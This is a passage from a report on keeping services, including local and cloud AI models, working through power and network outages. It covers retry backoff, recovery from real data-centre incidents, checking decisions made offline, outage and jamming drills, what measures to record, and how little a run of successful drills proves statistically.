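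Well-designed software waits longer after each failed attempt, for example one second, then two, then four, and adds a random delay so that thousands of devices do not all retry at once. It also limits retries to a small share of its requests. Mail servers work roughly this way, holding undelivered messages and retrying at intervals. When Microsoft's Exchange Online failed in November 2026, traffic ran 85 percent below normal for nearly 18 hours, then only 19 percent above normal as the queued mail arrived, according to *Microsoft's Outlook is back, and it brought 18 hours of mail with it* (Rijo, 2026).

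An operator can stagger the return too. If 10,000 tablets reconnect at random moments over ten minutes, the server gets about 17 a second. Even then, a service with 20 percent more capacity than its normal load needs five hours to catch up on one hour of stored work. Amazon held back some background work so that requests from waiting users went first, much as Yandex did after the drone strikes.

Restoring power is also only the first stage of recovery. On 7 February 2026, a transformer failed at a Microsoft data centre in the western United States. The site's generators started, but a control fault stopped them from taking over the load, and the batteries ran flat within minutes. All the equipment had power again three and a half hours after customers first noticed the failure, but the last services took almost 17 more hours to recover. Microsoft Azure attributes much of the delay to storage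 machines that timed out while downloading files they needed to start. A surge of automatic repair work also slowed the recovery of other machines, until engineers postponed the less important repairs. A site that might lose both power and communications should keep on local disks everything its machines need to start.

#### Records and decisions made offline

Chan and colleagues recommend timestamping each record so that the recipient can put the records in order. Timestamps help people reading the records, but software should use the counters described earlier to decide which change came first.

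Decisions made during the outage still need checking after the records are merged. Suppose an ambulance service sorted 1,000 calls with its local model during an outage, and its local and cloud models are as accurate as the roadside unit's. It can run all 1,000 through the cloud model afterwards. The two models should disagree on 9 percent (13 − 4) to 17 percent (13 + 4) of the calls, so staff would have 90 to 170 to check. They should start with patients who are still waiting, and also check a random sample of the calls on which the models agreed, because both can make the same mistake. The reruns can wait until the backlog of live work has cleared.

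### A test programme

#### Bad networks in the laboratory

Linux has a built-in tool that can delay or drop a computer's network traffic. Bychkov proposes a test, not yet run, that would use it on three Raspberry Pi boards, adding 200 milliseconds of delay and 5 percent packet loss while another program keeps their processors busy. Chan and colleagues suggest a sensible order for military tests: measure the task on a good network, add one type of disruption at a time, then repeat the tests with the fallback plan in use. Their four proposed cases, which also have no results yet, range from a small network in one country to a large one shared by several countries.

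The laboratory is the best place to test awkward cases, such as a link that works in only one direction, a service that returns wrong answers, or a recovery that lasts only two minutes. Recordings of links in the field make better test material than steady delays, because few real networks have steady delays.

#### Real power cuts

Starting the generators once a month would not have exposed the fault at Microsoft's data centre, because its generators did start. A proper test involves opening the main breaker and running the site's real load on the generators, beginning with the least important hall. The test should also last as long as the plan assumes, so a site that is supposed to have two days of fuel should run for two days, including a night shift and at least one delivery. Clogged filters and worn engines may not show up in the first hour.

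In April 2019, the US Army cut the power to Fort Bragg, in North Carolina, for about 12 hours without warning the people who lived and worked there. It wanted to find weaknesses in the base's infrastructure, operations and security under realistic conditions, and it later apologised for the disruption. A surprise test is more realistic because staff who know one is coming charge the batteries and call in the experts beforehand. A fair compromise is to hide the date from the staff being tested but tell the hospital, the fire service and anyone who depends on electrical medical equipment at home.

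Facebook has for years run drills in which it takes a whole data centre or region offline. On 4 October 2021, a faulty command disconnected its data centres from each other and from the internet. Power use at individual sites dropped by tens of megawatts, and bringing everything back at once could have damaged electrical systems. The company said its drills had taught engineers how to restore the load safely. But none of the drills had simulated the loss of the network between data centres.

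#### Jamming in the field

Most countries forbid private companies from jamming radio signals, so field trials need official permission or a military range. At Jammertest, an annual event on the Norwegian island of Andøya, the authorities jam and spoof satellite navigation signals, and companies can bring their equipment. A trial should include jamming that stops and starts, since steady jamming does not test the waiting time or the return to normal mode.

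The results should also state how often the link was lost. Killcommons does not give that number for the trials of the medics' offline computer, so readers cannot tell whether it survived a few disconnections or hundreds.

#### Tests that cause outages

Testing a backup system can cause the kind of damage the test was meant to prevent. In November 2026, the payroll and personnel software company Workday had a serious outage after services at its disaster-recovery site unexpectedly wrote to its live databases and left inconsistent data. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) links to an article whose headline attributes the outage to a backup test, but Hochstein could not find a public report from Workday. A standby site should have read-only access to live data until someone deliberately promotes it. Every drill also needs a person who can stop it and a limit, agreed beforehand, at which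 that person must stop it.

#### What to record

The medical measures below come from the evaluation Killcommons has planned, and the two on quality from Bychkov's definitions.

| Measure | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Time from the cut to the switch | Slow detection |
| Lowest quality reached | A local model below the minimum |
| Time until quality is acceptable, and until it is normal | A system stuck in its weaker mode |
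| Functions available while disconnected | Hidden dependence on the cloud |
| Time from taking a medical image to a finished report | A local computer too slow for the work |
| Queued records delivered after reconnection, and hours spent correcting them by hand | Lost or conflicting data |
| Number of switches and failed returns | Flapping |
| Battery charge or fuel used | Running times that were too optimistic |
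| Share of staff who could name the current mode | A display nobody notices |

Chan and colleagues propose measuring the network's performance and the mission's success separately, because people can sometimes finish the job over a poor link, or fail to act even when every message arrives.

#### How little 20 successes prove

Suppose that a system switches correctly in 20 drills out of 20. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)²⁰. The highest rate that the drills leave plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

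p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139

The system could therefore still fail about one time in seven.

| Successes in a row | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

One failure in 20 drills raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 22 percent. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent would take 25 years of monthly drills without a failure, and any major change to the equipment or software would restart the count.

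Laboratory tests can provide the large number of trials needed. At two minutes each, 300 automated switches take ten hours, so a computer can run them overnight after every software update. But the resulting 1 percent bound on the failure rate applies only to laboratory conditions, which don't include a flat starter battery, a locked door or an attacker who waits for fog. Real drills are for finding problems like these. Each drill should differ from the last, because twenty drills on weekday mornings with the chief engineer present provide little evidence of how well the switch would work on a Sunday night in January.
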